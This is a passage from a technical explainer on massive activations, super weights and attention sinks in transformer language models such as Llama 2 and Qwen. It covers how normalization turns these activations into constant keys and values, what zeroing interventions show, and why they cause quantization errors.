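In ordinary channels no eigenvalue stands out. In the channels with massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found one eigenvalue $\lambda$ that was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Its eigenvector $s$ is the trigger direction. RMSNorm has given $h$ the length $\sqrt{d}$, so if $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$, then $s \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ and

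$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

(The March 2026 preprint prints the final expression as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which does not follow from the square before it.)

Llama 2 7B has $d = 4{,}096$ channels. With $\lambda = 1$ for illustration, a token whose cosine with the trigger direction is 0.8 produces an output of about 2,621, close to the value measured in the model. A token with a cosine of 0.05 produces about 10. A 16-fold difference in cosine therefore becomes a 256-fold difference in output. The figure of 10 is rough because SiLU is not close to the identity for ordinary tokens.

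In Llama 2 7B, the affected channels share nearly the same trigger direction but have different eigenvalues, which explains why massive activations appear in all of these channels at once and in fixed proportions. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured four values across two tokens, with two channels each: 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the two largest values belong to one token and the two smallest to the other, the ratio between the channels is 1.69 for the first token and 1.68 for the second, which is consistent with fixed proportions. By the formula, the second token's cosine with the trigger direction would be a little over half the first token's.

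The matrices $U_k$ are unusually large only for the affected channels in the step-up and step-down blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues worked out the details for Llama 2 7B and report that other models share the general mechanism but differ in how their weights implement it.

### Super weights

A single term of the sum in $U_k$ can supply the large eigenvalue. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ both point along $s$, that term has $s$ as its eigenvector and contributes

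$$\lambda \approx D_{ki}\,\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert.$$

The weights of Llama 2 7B have this structure. For the affected channels, $W_{\text{down}}$ contains a few abnormally large entries, and the matching rows of the other two matrices are nearly parallel. Yu, Wang and colleagues had already described such entries in 2024 and called them super weights.

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) locates the super weight in Llama 2 7B at row 2533, column 7890 of a down-projection matrix. Channel 2533 is one of the two channels, along with 1415, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found the model's massive activations. The paper places the matrix in the "first" feed-forward block, while the step-up block is in the second layer. These are the same block if the paper numbers layers from zero.

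Removing a single super weight can raise a model's perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Part of the reason is probably that the super weight helps to produce massive activations, since Llama 2 7B's performance also collapses when its massive activations are set to zero.

A super weight is only part of the mechanism. Each entry of $W_{\text{down}}$ writes to one channel, so channel 1415 needs a large entry of its own, and an entry has an effect only if the gate and up rows respond to the token. The compression study replaced the down-projection matrix with simpler approximations of increasing accuracy. Recovering the super weight was necessary but not sufficient for recovering the outlier activations. A layer without a super weight gave similar results, so the study attributed the sensitivity to the structure of the whole matrix.

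*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) measured activations in a much smaller model, the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. For 100 prompts, it compared the largest values in the feed-forward blocks with the average. The mean ratio was between 5 and 10 in most layers, but it rose to 41 in layer 2, 52 in layer 3 and 50 in layer 21. Step-up and step-down blocks would produce this pattern, although the study did not check whether the late peak cancels the early ones.

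### Why the first token sets off the amplifier

Almost any token will trigger the amplifier if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text. The share that developed massive activations ranged from 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens did. The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their input vectors had hardly moved from their random starting values.

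Because the first token can attend only to itself, its attention weight is exactly 1 in every head and softmax has no effect. If $V_a$ is the value matrix of head $a$ and $O_a$ is the matrix that writes the head's output back to the residual stream, the whole attention block reduces to one fixed matrix $M$:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(h) = \sum_a O_a V_a h = M h.$$

$M$ is the same in every text, so training can shape it to turn whatever word comes first towards the trigger direction. For this to work, $M$ must send nearly all words in the same direction, which a fixed matrix need not do. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that $M$ does this, but how training arrives at such a matrix is a separate question.

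Later tokens pass through the same matrices, but their attention output mixes their own value with the values of other tokens. This mixing can lower a token's cosine with the trigger direction, and the output shrinks with the square of that cosine. If the cosine falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the output in the example above drops from 2,621 to 164.

This also explains how models without a dedicated start token get a constant sink, even though their first token is an ordinary word whose input vector differs between texts. Qwen3-4B, the main example in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, is one such model.

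Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use this token because a constant stored there is available throughout the text. They also suggest that massive activations appear only after a few layers because the model first needs to process the token's meaning and pass it on to other positions. These suggestions address why the arrangement would be useful and are compatible with the amplifier as an explanation of how it works.

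### How full stops and line breaks imitate the first token

Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama 2 13B and GPT-2. In Llama 2 70B, Mixtral and several other models, they also found them at full stops, line breaks and commas, and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these delimiters behave like a first token because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. The cause is the learned scale after RMSNorm, which multiplies each channel by its own factor. A token's vector comes out longer than the others if its large channels coincide with the large factors. Delimiters' input vectors are nearly parallel to the vector of factors, so they gain more length than most. The extra length raises their attention scores with themselves, and many heads then treat them in isolation,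 much as they do the first token.

This account does not explain why only the first full stop in Llama 2 7B carries massive activations. If full stops attend to themselves regardless of what precedes them, later ones should carry massive activations too. A later full stop may divide its attention between itself and the first one, whose key is equally prominent, and so no longer attend almost only to itself, as the account requires.

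A technique from quantization research supports this idea. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that put the stored key and value of a suitable token in front of the input. The input tokens then attend to this prefix, and none of them develops a massive activation. A token therefore seems to develop a massive activation only if no earlier token already serves as a sink for it.

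### What normalization contributes to the amplification

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that the learned scale has an effect in the step-up layer itself. In Qwen3-4B, before layer 7, the normalization that precedes the feed-forward block produces vectors of similar length for the first token and the other tokens. In layer 7, the first token's vector is much longer, and more of its length lies in the channels with the largest learned factors. The feed-forward block then amplifies the difference. According to the paper, the feed-forward block is the main driver of the massive activation, and the normalization regulates its size.

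This fits the quadratic account, in which Sun, Canziani and colleagues absorb the learned scale into the feed-forward matrices. The input enters the product twice, through the gate and the up-projection, so doubling the length of the normalized vector quadruples the output. The normalization and the feed-forward block amplify the input together, and the two papers differ in how much of the amplification they attribute to each.

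Studies disagree on whether one layer is always responsible. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* holds that massive activations emerge in a single layer in every model family it examined, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues list two step-up blocks for Qwen2.5 7B, in layers 4 and 5. This minor disagreement may depend on how large a value has to be to count as massive, but "one or two early layers" is the safer description.

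*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* also weakened the constant vector without removing it. From layer 7 onwards, it masked some of the channels that have large learned factors at the input to attention, which partly reduced the attention sinks. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, with no further training, masking at a rate of 0.1 raised average accuracy on five tests from 64.4% to about 64.9%. The gain is small, but models fail badly when massive activations are set to zero, so the lack of harm here suggests that the model needs the constant vector but not at its full strength.

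### Can a model do without the amplifier?

To test whether models need SwiGLU to produce massive activations, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained new ones. Their baseline is a 7-billion-parameter Llama-type model, trained from scratch on web text for a stated total of 100 billion tokens. The listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong. The baseline reached a perplexity of 10.1, a sink ratio of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818. Their sink ratio counts a sink at any token in the first half of the text, so it is at least as high as the version that considers only the first token.

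They then replaced the feed-forward blocks and left the other settings unchanged. One variant used the older two-layer design with a nonlinear function called GeLU and no gate. Another used a single linear layer. A third had no feed-forward blocks, only additional attention layers.

| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
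| GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| None (attention only) | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

All four models developed sinks and very large activations. The GeLU result shows that a block does not need to square its input to produce them. GeLU, like SiLU, passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged, so without a gate to multiply by, the output grows only in proportion to the alignment, and the block needs larger weights to produce equally large activations. GPT-2, which predates SwiGLU, also has massive activations.

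The other two models lack a nonlinear feed-forward block, and their largest activations are about a fifth as big or less. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, these values build up gradually over several layers, whereas SwiGLU and GeLU blocks produce their largest activations in one step. The sudden jump is therefore a feature of models with nonlinear feed-forward blocks, which include nearly all language models in use. It is less certain that 637 and 688 count as massive activations, because the results include no medians to compare them with.

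The model without feed-forward blocks had the smallest maximum activation but the highest sink ratio, so the sink ratio did not follow activation size. If massive activations help to create sinks, their size seems to matter little beyond a certain point.

### Models in which only some layers use softmax

The experiments so far don't explain why the activation persists through almost the whole network. It might persist because nothing removes it, or because every later attention layer uses it. Hybrid models help distinguish between these explanations. They use full softmax attention in only a few layers and replace it in the rest with a mechanism that needs less computation, such as linear attention, which summarizes the preceding text in a fixed-size memory.

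Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that hybrid linear attention models write massive activations just before each softmax layer and remove them afterwards. They tracked one channel of the sink token in a model with softmax attention in every twelfth layer. Layer 11 wrote a large value into that channel. In layer 12, a softmax layer, later tokens attended disproportionately to the sink token, and an update of opposite sign then cancelled most of the value.

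They checked the timing in ten such models, covering five kinds of linear attention at two sizes, with 500 texts. In the run of linear layers before each softmax layer, the sink token's largest value peaked in the last linear layer in 99.4% to 100% of cases. This figure alone is weak evidence, because values that simply grew with depth would also peak there. But the peaks were less pronounced and less precisely placed at tokens that were not sinks.

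Su, Sun and colleagues ran a better test by training 340-million-parameter models with a single softmax attention layer, placed early, in the middle or late. The peak always formed immediately before that layer, so it isn't tied to an early position. Massive activations probably appear early in ordinary transformers because these models use softmax attention from the first layer.

The massive activation persists more strongly when softmax attention recurs more often. Su, Sun and colleagues measured how much of the peak remained, on average, in the linear layers between softmax layers. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model using Gated DeltaNet, a type of linear attention, 18% remained when every twelfth layer used softmax, 27% when every sixth did and 78% when every third did. All five kinds of linear attention showed the same trend, though at different rates. With softmax in every layer, the separate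 peaks merge into the plateau of an ordinary transformer. The researchers also saw peaks and plateaus in 12 publicly available hybrid models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters, including some from the Qwen3.5 family.

These results are hard to explain by pre-norm alone. The linear layers in these hybrids also use pre-norm, so a large value could persist through them, yet the models often use an update to remove it. Pre-norm lets a massive activation persist through many layers, but the results favor the view that models seem to produce one because it serves a function in softmax attention, rather than as a by-product of normalization.

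The models also depend on these activations. Su, Sun and colleagues set the first token's four largest values to zero at the input to every softmax layer in six Gated DeltaNet hybrids, and average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, but accuracy on the hardest test of finding a fact hidden in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. In two of the models, they also tried setting four random values to zero instead, and performance stayed close to normal.

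They then did the reverse, keeping the values high between softmax layers. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3% to 37.1%. The method needs values from a normal run of the model first, so it is more useful as an experiment than as a way to improve the model. The linear layers in between may benefit from a constant signal, which would mean that softmax layers aren't the only ones that use massive activations. But the gain could also come from a stronger signal at the next softmax layer.

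## How normalization turns a massive activation into a constant key and value

RMSNorm rescales every token's vector to the same length before it reaches an attention head. For a sink token, this shrinks the huge channels to a moderate size and pushes all the others close to zero. The resulting vector hardly depends on the text, so neither do the key and value computed from it.

### RMSNorm on a vector with two huge channels

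Take a token with 4,096 channels, as in Llama 2 7B. Two channels hold 2,500 and 1,500, and the other 4,094 hold values of about 0.2. The length of the vector is

$$\lVert h\rVert=\sqrt{2500^2+1500^2+4094\times 0.2^2}\approx 2{,}915.5.$$

RMSNorm multiplies every channel by $\sqrt{4096}/2915.5 = 64/2915.5 \approx 0.022$:

$$2500 \to 54.9, \qquad 1500 \to 32.9, \qquad 0.2 \to 0.0044.$$

Without the two huge channels, the vector would have a length of 12.8, and RMSNorm would scale the ordinary channels up to about 1. The two huge values therefore make the other channels about 228 times smaller after normalization.

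Only those ordinary channels differ from one text to another. If all 4,094 of them had the opposite sign in a second text, the cosine similarity between the two normalized vectors would still be 0.99996.

The same arithmetic explains why sink tokens look alike even when their massive activations differ in size. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured four values in Llama 2 7B, whose ratios suggest that one token has 2,622 and 1,547 and another has 802 and 477. If so, with ordinary channels at 0.2, RMSNorm turns the first pair into 55.1 and 32.5 and the second into 55.0 and 32.7. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this convergence in the same model. The vectors of tokens that will carry massive activations point in various directions before the step-up block, but their cosine similarities approach 1 after it.

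Once a massive activation is large enough, increasing it further barely changes the normalized vector. If the massive values in the example were ten times larger, they would still normalize to 54.9 and 32.9, and no channel can exceed 64. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but its sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. With a single value of only 100, the ordinary channels would make up about 13% of the vector's length, compared with 0.4% in the example.

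GPT-2 and Phi-2 use an older operation, LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the channels and divides by their standard deviation. A few huge values dominate the standard deviation just as they dominate the length. Sun, Chen and colleagues traced both operations and found that each produces a vector with a few large entries and the rest close to zero.

The vector is also nearly constant from layer to layer. *OrthoRank* (2025) compared the vectors of the same token across the layers of five Llama models. Once the sink had formed, its vector stayed similar even between distant layers, while the vectors of the tokens at positions 50 and 100 each became less similar as the distance between layers grew. Each attention layer can therefore fit its own key and value matrices to almost the same input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues accordingly describe massive activations as implicit parameters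 of the model.

Normalization of a massive activation does not explain every sink. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found a sink already present in the layer where the massive activation emerges. Attention comes before the feed-forward block in that layer, so the block's output cannot have caused this sink. The paper attributes it to a vector that already had a rigid direction before the block enlarged it.

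Some models place a fixed start token before every text. That token's vector is the same in every text, so these models don't need a massive activation to make the first token's key constant. The massive activation can still give the key a distinctive direction, and it can make other sinks, such as full stops, resemble the first token.

### A short key at a small angle to the queries

Let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the columns of a head's key matrix that correspond to the two huge channels. The sink's key is then

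$$k_{\text{sink}} = W_K\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) \approx 54.9\,w_a + 32.9\,w_b.$$

The learned scale after RMSNorm multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, which the projection matrix can absorb. A key in Llama 2 7B has 128 dimensions, but the two matrix columns for the massive channels span at most a plane, and the fixed ratio between those channels confines the key to roughly one line in that plane. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink keys typically occupy one or two dimensions. The keys of ordinary tokens also occupy a limited region, but a far larger one.

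The two columns work almost like parameters reserved for the sink. Suppose they are perpendicular, each has a length of 0.08, and together they give the sink a key of length 5. An ordinary token with values of about 1 in the same channels receives a contribution of only about 0.11 from them, which is negligible in a key of length 15. Training can therefore adjust the sink's key with little effect on other tokens' keys.

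It can also keep the key short, as Gu and colleagues found for the first token. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's values were also short. *KVSink* (Su and Yuan, 2025) reports short queries, keys and values for both sink tokens in layer 3 of Llama 2 7B.

A short key can still win because the attention score also depends on the angle:

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}=\frac{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos(q,k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

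Suppose a head has 128 dimensions, the query and the ordinary keys have length 15, and the cosine between the query and each ordinary key is −0.3. Each ordinary token then scores about −6.0. A sink key of length 5 with a cosine of 0.6 scores about 4.0. Among 999 ordinary tokens, the sink gets about 95% of the attention, even though its key is a third as long as theirs.

The signs of the scores in this example match what Sun, Chen and colleagues saw. They found that in the layers after the massive activations appear, most scores between ordinary tokens are negative and the scores for sink tokens are slightly positive. The large cosine for the sink key matches the small angle that Gu and colleagues measured in Llama 3 8B.

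*KeyDiff* (2025), a study of which keys a model can delete to save memory, helps explain the negative scores. Most keys in a head lie at a small angle to the head's average key, most queries lie close to the average query, and the two averages had a negative cosine similarity in every head. The paper infers that a short sink key can score highly only by being as parallel as possible to the queries. This is slightly too strong, because attention depends on differences between scores. In the example, a key of length zero would score 0, compared with −6 for ordinary tokens, and would receive about 29% of the attention. The rest of the sink's attention comes from its alignment with the queries.

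*SinkRouter* (2026) also found short keys for the start token, in a compact cluster apart from most other keys. In a two-dimensional projection, that cluster was close to the average of all keys. The sink key could still point in a different direction from the average key, because the projection discards most of the directions in which keys can differ, and two short keys can be close together while pointing in different directions. The sink key therefore need not score poorly, even if the average key points away from the queries, as in *KeyDiff*.

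Every head receives the same constant input from the sink token, but only some heads have a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the difference to the queries of ordinary tokens, which lie closer to the sink's key than to other keys in heads with a sink, and about equally close to both in heads without one. They illustrate this with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional data in a way that preserves neighborhoods better than distances, so the cosines that Gu and colleagues measured are stronger evidence of alignment.

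Llama models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with their position in the text, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. A sink key aligned with a query 10 tokens away could be badly aligned with a query 1,000 tokens away. But the encoding rotates different pairs of dimensions at different speeds, and a sink can work at every distance if the alignment lies mainly in slowly rotating pairs. Chen and colleagues treat stability under these rotations as a separate part of their explanation of the constant vector. Gu and colleagues measured the angles after the rotation, so their result already accounts for it.

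### Sinks and the size of a head

If a sink needs a direction of its own, sinks should be harder to form in heads with few dimensions. In an eight-dimensional head, reserving one or two dimensions for the sink takes up a large part of the space needed to compare ordinary tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training variants of their 7-billion-parameter baseline. One series kept 32 heads per layer and varied the dimension of each head. Another kept the total at 4,096 dimensions per layer, so models with smaller heads had more of them.

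| Dimensions per head | Perplexity, 32 heads | Sink ratio, 32 heads | Perplexity, 4,096 dimensions in total | Sink ratio, 4,096 dimensions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 10.7 | 11.0% |
| 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 10.4 | 30.8% |
| 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 10.3 | 41.1% |
| 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 10.2 | 44.1% |
| 128 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 256 | – | – | 10.1 | 52.1% |

With 32 heads, the sink ratio rises from 4.1% to 46.0% as the heads grow from 8 to 128 dimensions. This comparison is confounded because smaller heads also reduce the model's attention capacity and worsen its predictions, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that badly optimized models tend to have fewer sinks. Keeping the total dimension across heads fixed is a better test, and the ratio still rises from 11.0% to 52.1% as the heads grow. Perplexity is the same at 128 and 256 dimensions, yet the larger heads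 have more sinks. The number of heads matters less. With 128 dimensions per head, the sink ratio is 37.1% for 8 heads and 46.0% for 32.

These results support the geometric account but don't establish it. The sink ratio is the share of heads that form sinks, so a layer with 512 small heads and a ratio of 11.0% has about 56 sinks, while a layer with 32 large heads and a ratio of 46.0% has about 15. Small heads can evidently form sinks, but they may do so less often because they have limited space or because the model divides its work differently among 512 heads. Measuring the angle between sink keys and ordinary keys at each head size would distinguish these explanations better than counting sinks.

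### The constant part of a head's output

The value follows the same arithmetic as the key. It is a fixed combination of two columns of the value matrix, so it is nearly the same for every sink token and every text. Sun, Chen and colleagues divide a head's output at token $t$ into what comes from the set of sink tokens $\mathcal{C}$ and what comes from all others:

$$o_t=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\alpha_{ti}v_i+\sum_{i\notin\mathcal{C}}\alpha_{ti}v_i .$$

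If all the sink tokens share one value vector $b$, the first sum simplifies to

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\alpha_{ti}v_i\approx P_t\,b,\qquad P_t=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\alpha_{ti}.$$

This is the implicit attention bias. Su, Zhang and colleagues describe it in their survey as a fixed, input-independent term, but that is strictly true only if the sinks' total share of the attention, $P_t$, is also constant. If $P_t$ rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the bias vector becomes 10% longer. If a head attends to a token it is copying instead of to the sink, the bias almost disappears, whereas the bias term of a linear layer is the same for every input.

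Sun, Chen and colleagues plotted the sink part for the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in Llama 2 7B, where the sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop, and found it nearly identical at every token. They then compared four more short prompts in layers 3, 15 and 30, at the tokens after both sinks. Within each layer, the sink part was very similar across prompts, even though the prompts began with different words. Because the plots show the components of the vectors, they test both the direction of $b$ and the stability of $P_t$, but they cover only one model and five short prompts.

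Su and Yuan computed the average cosine similarity of the sink part across tokens in every head of Llama 2 7B, and found the sink part highly consistent wherever attention sinks were present. This is weaker evidence for a bias that does not depend on the input than the comparison across prompts by Sun, Chen and colleagues. With a single sink token, the sink part is always a positive multiple of that token's value vector, so its cosine similarity between any two tokens in the text is exactly 1, even if the value would be different in another text. With two sinks, as in Su and Yuan's example, the measure does test whether the two value vectors are similar, but it is still unaffected by changes in $P_t$.

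A constant contribution can also be too small to matter, as in the no-op sinks that Fesser and colleagues found in vision transformers. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) tested this by setting the first token's value vector to zero and leaving its key unchanged, in all heads or only in those where the first token received more than 75% of the attention on average. The paper concludes that in heads with strong sinks, the first token's value carries no useful information and the token mainly absorbs surplus attention.

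For such heads, "bias" is a slightly misleading name, because they add almost nothing to the residual stream. They depend on the sink for its constant key. Gu and colleagues make this distinction by describing sinks as acting more like key biases, which store extra attention without contributing to the values.

### What the zero and mean interventions test

Much of the case that massive activations act as biases rests on interventions by Sun, Chen and colleagues, who changed four values in Llama 2 7B, only in the layer where they first appear. Setting the values to zero ruined the model. Setting them to their averages did no harm, and perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. In Llama 2 13B, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with averages. Setting the same number of typical values to zero did no harm.

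Zeroing also gives the key matrices an input they were not trained on. In the worked example, setting the two huge channels to zero makes RMSNorm enlarge the ordinary channels from 0.0044 to about 1, and the sink token's vector becomes perpendicular to its usual direction. The control that zeroes typical values doesn't test for this, because changing four channels from 0.2 to zero barely affects the normalization.

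Replacing the values with their averages is a very mild intervention, because the two largest values in Llama 2 7B each have a standard deviation of only about 5.5% of their average. If they grow and shrink together, as the fixed ratio between channels implies, RMSNorm cancels the variation before attention receives the vector. The result confirms that the model does not use the small variation in these values, but this variation barely reached the attention heads even before the replacement.

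An experiment on vision transformers is a stricter test of whether massive activations act as biases. Some of these models include registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations appear in only one register. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the value of every channel of every register, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. The largest model's accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, stayed at 87.0%, and the smallest model's fell only from 81.9% to 81.7%. Registers can attend to the whole image, so they could have carried information about it, but the models evidently did not rely on such information.

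Zeroing massive activations does not harm every language model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the interventions on a wider range of models, this time with a start token, in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for eight of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
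| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Performance collapses in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, drops sharply in Falcon 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and hardly changes in the last four models. The claim that massive activations are indispensable is therefore too general. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would be affected, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worse where massive activations appear abruptly, stay constant and then disappear abruptly.

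That tendency suggests that some models may recover from the intervention. Owen and colleagues also changed the values only where they first appear. In Falcon 2 11B, the largest activation rises in several steps across the middle layers, so later blocks may write back what the intervention removed. If so, the loss is small because the model can rebuild its massive activations, and the result doesn't show that it can do without them. Recovery is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because massive activations also grow across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, and zeroing them harms that model considerably. Setting the values to zero again after every layer would show whether a model can recover.

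The column of averages is even less informative than in the original experiment, where Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the start token, so the first word varied. When every text begins with the same start token, that token's massive activations are identical across texts, and replacing them with their average changes nothing. The replacement therefore tests the claim only for massive activations at later tokens.

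Zeroing the massive activations leaves the start token's vector constant across texts, yet Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B still collapse. These models therefore need the first token's vector both to be constant and to point in the direction that their matrices were trained on.

Owen and colleagues also doubt that normalization is central, because attention still concentrated on a few tokens in a model they trained without it. This shows that a model can learn sinks in another way, but models with RMSNorm may still use the mechanism described here.

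### When every token carries the massive activation

A text that repeats one token from the beginning removes the contrast between the sink and the other tokens. In Llama-type models, which add no position information to the token vectors themselves, every token starts with the same vector $x$ and therefore has the same value $v=W_V\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$. Since attention weights sum to one, the output at token $t$ is

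$$o_t=\sum_{j\le t}\alpha_{tj}v=v,$$

whatever the weights are. This is also the first token's output. The feed-forward block then receives identical vectors at every position, and the argument repeats in the next layer. When the step-up block writes a massive activation into the first token, it writes the same one into all the others.

No token now has a distinctive key. Even attention would give the first token about 7% of the attention on average, far below the 30% threshold for a sink. Rotary encoding makes the weights somewhat uneven, but Gu and colleagues still measured a sink ratio of zero in Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In GPT2-XL, the ratio fell only from 77% to 62%. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors, so repeated tokens never have identical vectors.

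*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traced the effect to individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. The neurons that produce the first token's large vector also respond strongly to repeated tokens, because the first attention layer cannot distinguish a single token from a run of copies. The paper uses this to explain why language models often fail when a user asks them to repeat a word many times.

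On such a text, every token has the value vector that normally belongs to the sink, so every head outputs exactly that vector, however it divides its attention. The heads therefore still produce the implicit attention bias at full strength. The sink ratio is zero because a massive activation attracts attention only if most other tokens lack one, so no particular token becomes a sink.

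## Which quantization outliers the mechanism explains

In the last step of the proposed mechanism, massive activations cause low-precision arithmetic to fail. Rounding experiments support this step in several widely used models. But outlier features, the channels that are large at many tokens, also cause rounding errors, and the mechanism does not explain why these features exist.

### One step size for a whole array

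Symmetric 8-bit quantization replaces each value $x$ in an array with a whole number of steps between −127 and 127:

$$\hat{x} = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{x}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |x|}{127}.$$

Any value smaller than half a step rounds to zero. If the whole array shares one step size, this includes every value smaller than 1/254 of the largest.

Sun, Chen and colleagues ranked the magnitudes in the residual stream of Llama 2 7B at one layer. The largest, 2,622, gives a quantization step of about 20.6, so magnitudes below about 10.3 round to zero. The table gives this calculation for several ranks, with and without the four massive activations. Removing them reduces the step to about 1.24.

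| Rank | Magnitude | After rounding | After rounding, massive activations removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 2,622 | 2,622 | – |
| 4th | 477.3 | 474.9 | – |
| 5th | 156.9 | 165.2 | 156.9 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 41.3 | 45.7 |
| 100th | 10.6 | 20.6 | 11.1 |
| Top 1% | 1.1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Top 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Only about a hundred values remain nonzero after rounding. Removing the massive activations keeps the top 1% nonzero, but the fifth-largest value still makes the rounding step so large that most of the others become zero. Removal would help Llama 2 13B more, because its two massive activations set a step of about 10. Without them, the next-largest value, 51, would set a step of 0.4, which is the size of the median.

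These figures describe the residual stream, but engineers mainly need to round the inputs to weight matrices, so that the hardware can multiply integers. In a pre-norm model, attention and feed-forward blocks receive the stream only after RMSNorm has shrunk the massive activations. In the earlier example, the sink token's largest value after RMSNorm is 54.9, and ordinary values are about 1. The rounding step is then 0.43, so a value of 1 becomes 0.86, which is coarse but far better than zero.

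The worst case may be inside the step-up block. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined the vector that the down-projection matrix multiplies in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. At the sink tokens, channel 7890 of this vector reached up to a thousand times the average magnitude. (The super weight described earlier is in the matrix column that multiplies this channel.) No normalization comes between this vector and the matrix. A single 8-bit scale would therefore have a step of about eight times the average and round values below about four times the average to zero, which is probably most of what the block computes for ordinary tokens.

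### Separate scales for tokens and channels

Giving each token its own step size confines the damage. The sink token in the table keeps its step of 20.6, but a token whose largest value is 2 has a step of 0.016 and turns 0.2 into 0.205. This suits integer hardware because a token's scale factors out of the matrix product. If token $t$ has the value $x_{tc} \approx s_t n_{tc}$ in channel $c$, where $n_{tc}$ is a whole number, then

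$$y_{tk} = \sum_c x_{tc}\,w_{ck} \approx s_t \sum_c n_{tc}\,w_{ck}.$$

This remedy fails when a channel is large at every token. If one channel holds 60 everywhere, every token has a step of 0.47, and its values of 0.2 round to zero. A separate scale $s_c$ for each channel would help, but it would have to stay inside the sum, so the hardware could no longer add up plain integers. *LLM.int8()* avoids this problem by keeping the outlier channels in 16 bits. SmoothQuant divides each channel by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which moves some of the quantization difficulty from the activations to the weights.

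The harm also depends on the number of bits. An outlier feature with a magnitude of 6.0, the threshold set by Dettmers and colleagues, gives a step of 0.047 at 8 bits, so a value of 0.2 rounds to 0.19. A 4-bit grid has only seven steps on either side of zero, so the step is 0.86 and 0.2 rounds to zero.

In *Prefixing Attention Sinks can Mitigate Activation Outliers for Large Language Model Quantization*, Son, Park and colleagues (2024) tested these remedies on five models, with both weights and activations quantized to 8 bits. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text. A fixed scale is one chosen in advance from sample texts.

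| Scheme | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | OPT-6.7B | BLOOM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, no rounding | 5.47 | 6.13 | 5.25 | 10.86 | 11.37 |
| One fixed scale per array | 9,250 | 9,759 | 85.5 | 11.45 | 11.93 |
| One fixed scale, with SmoothQuant | 15,440 | 14,023 | 618 | 10.85 | 11.55 |
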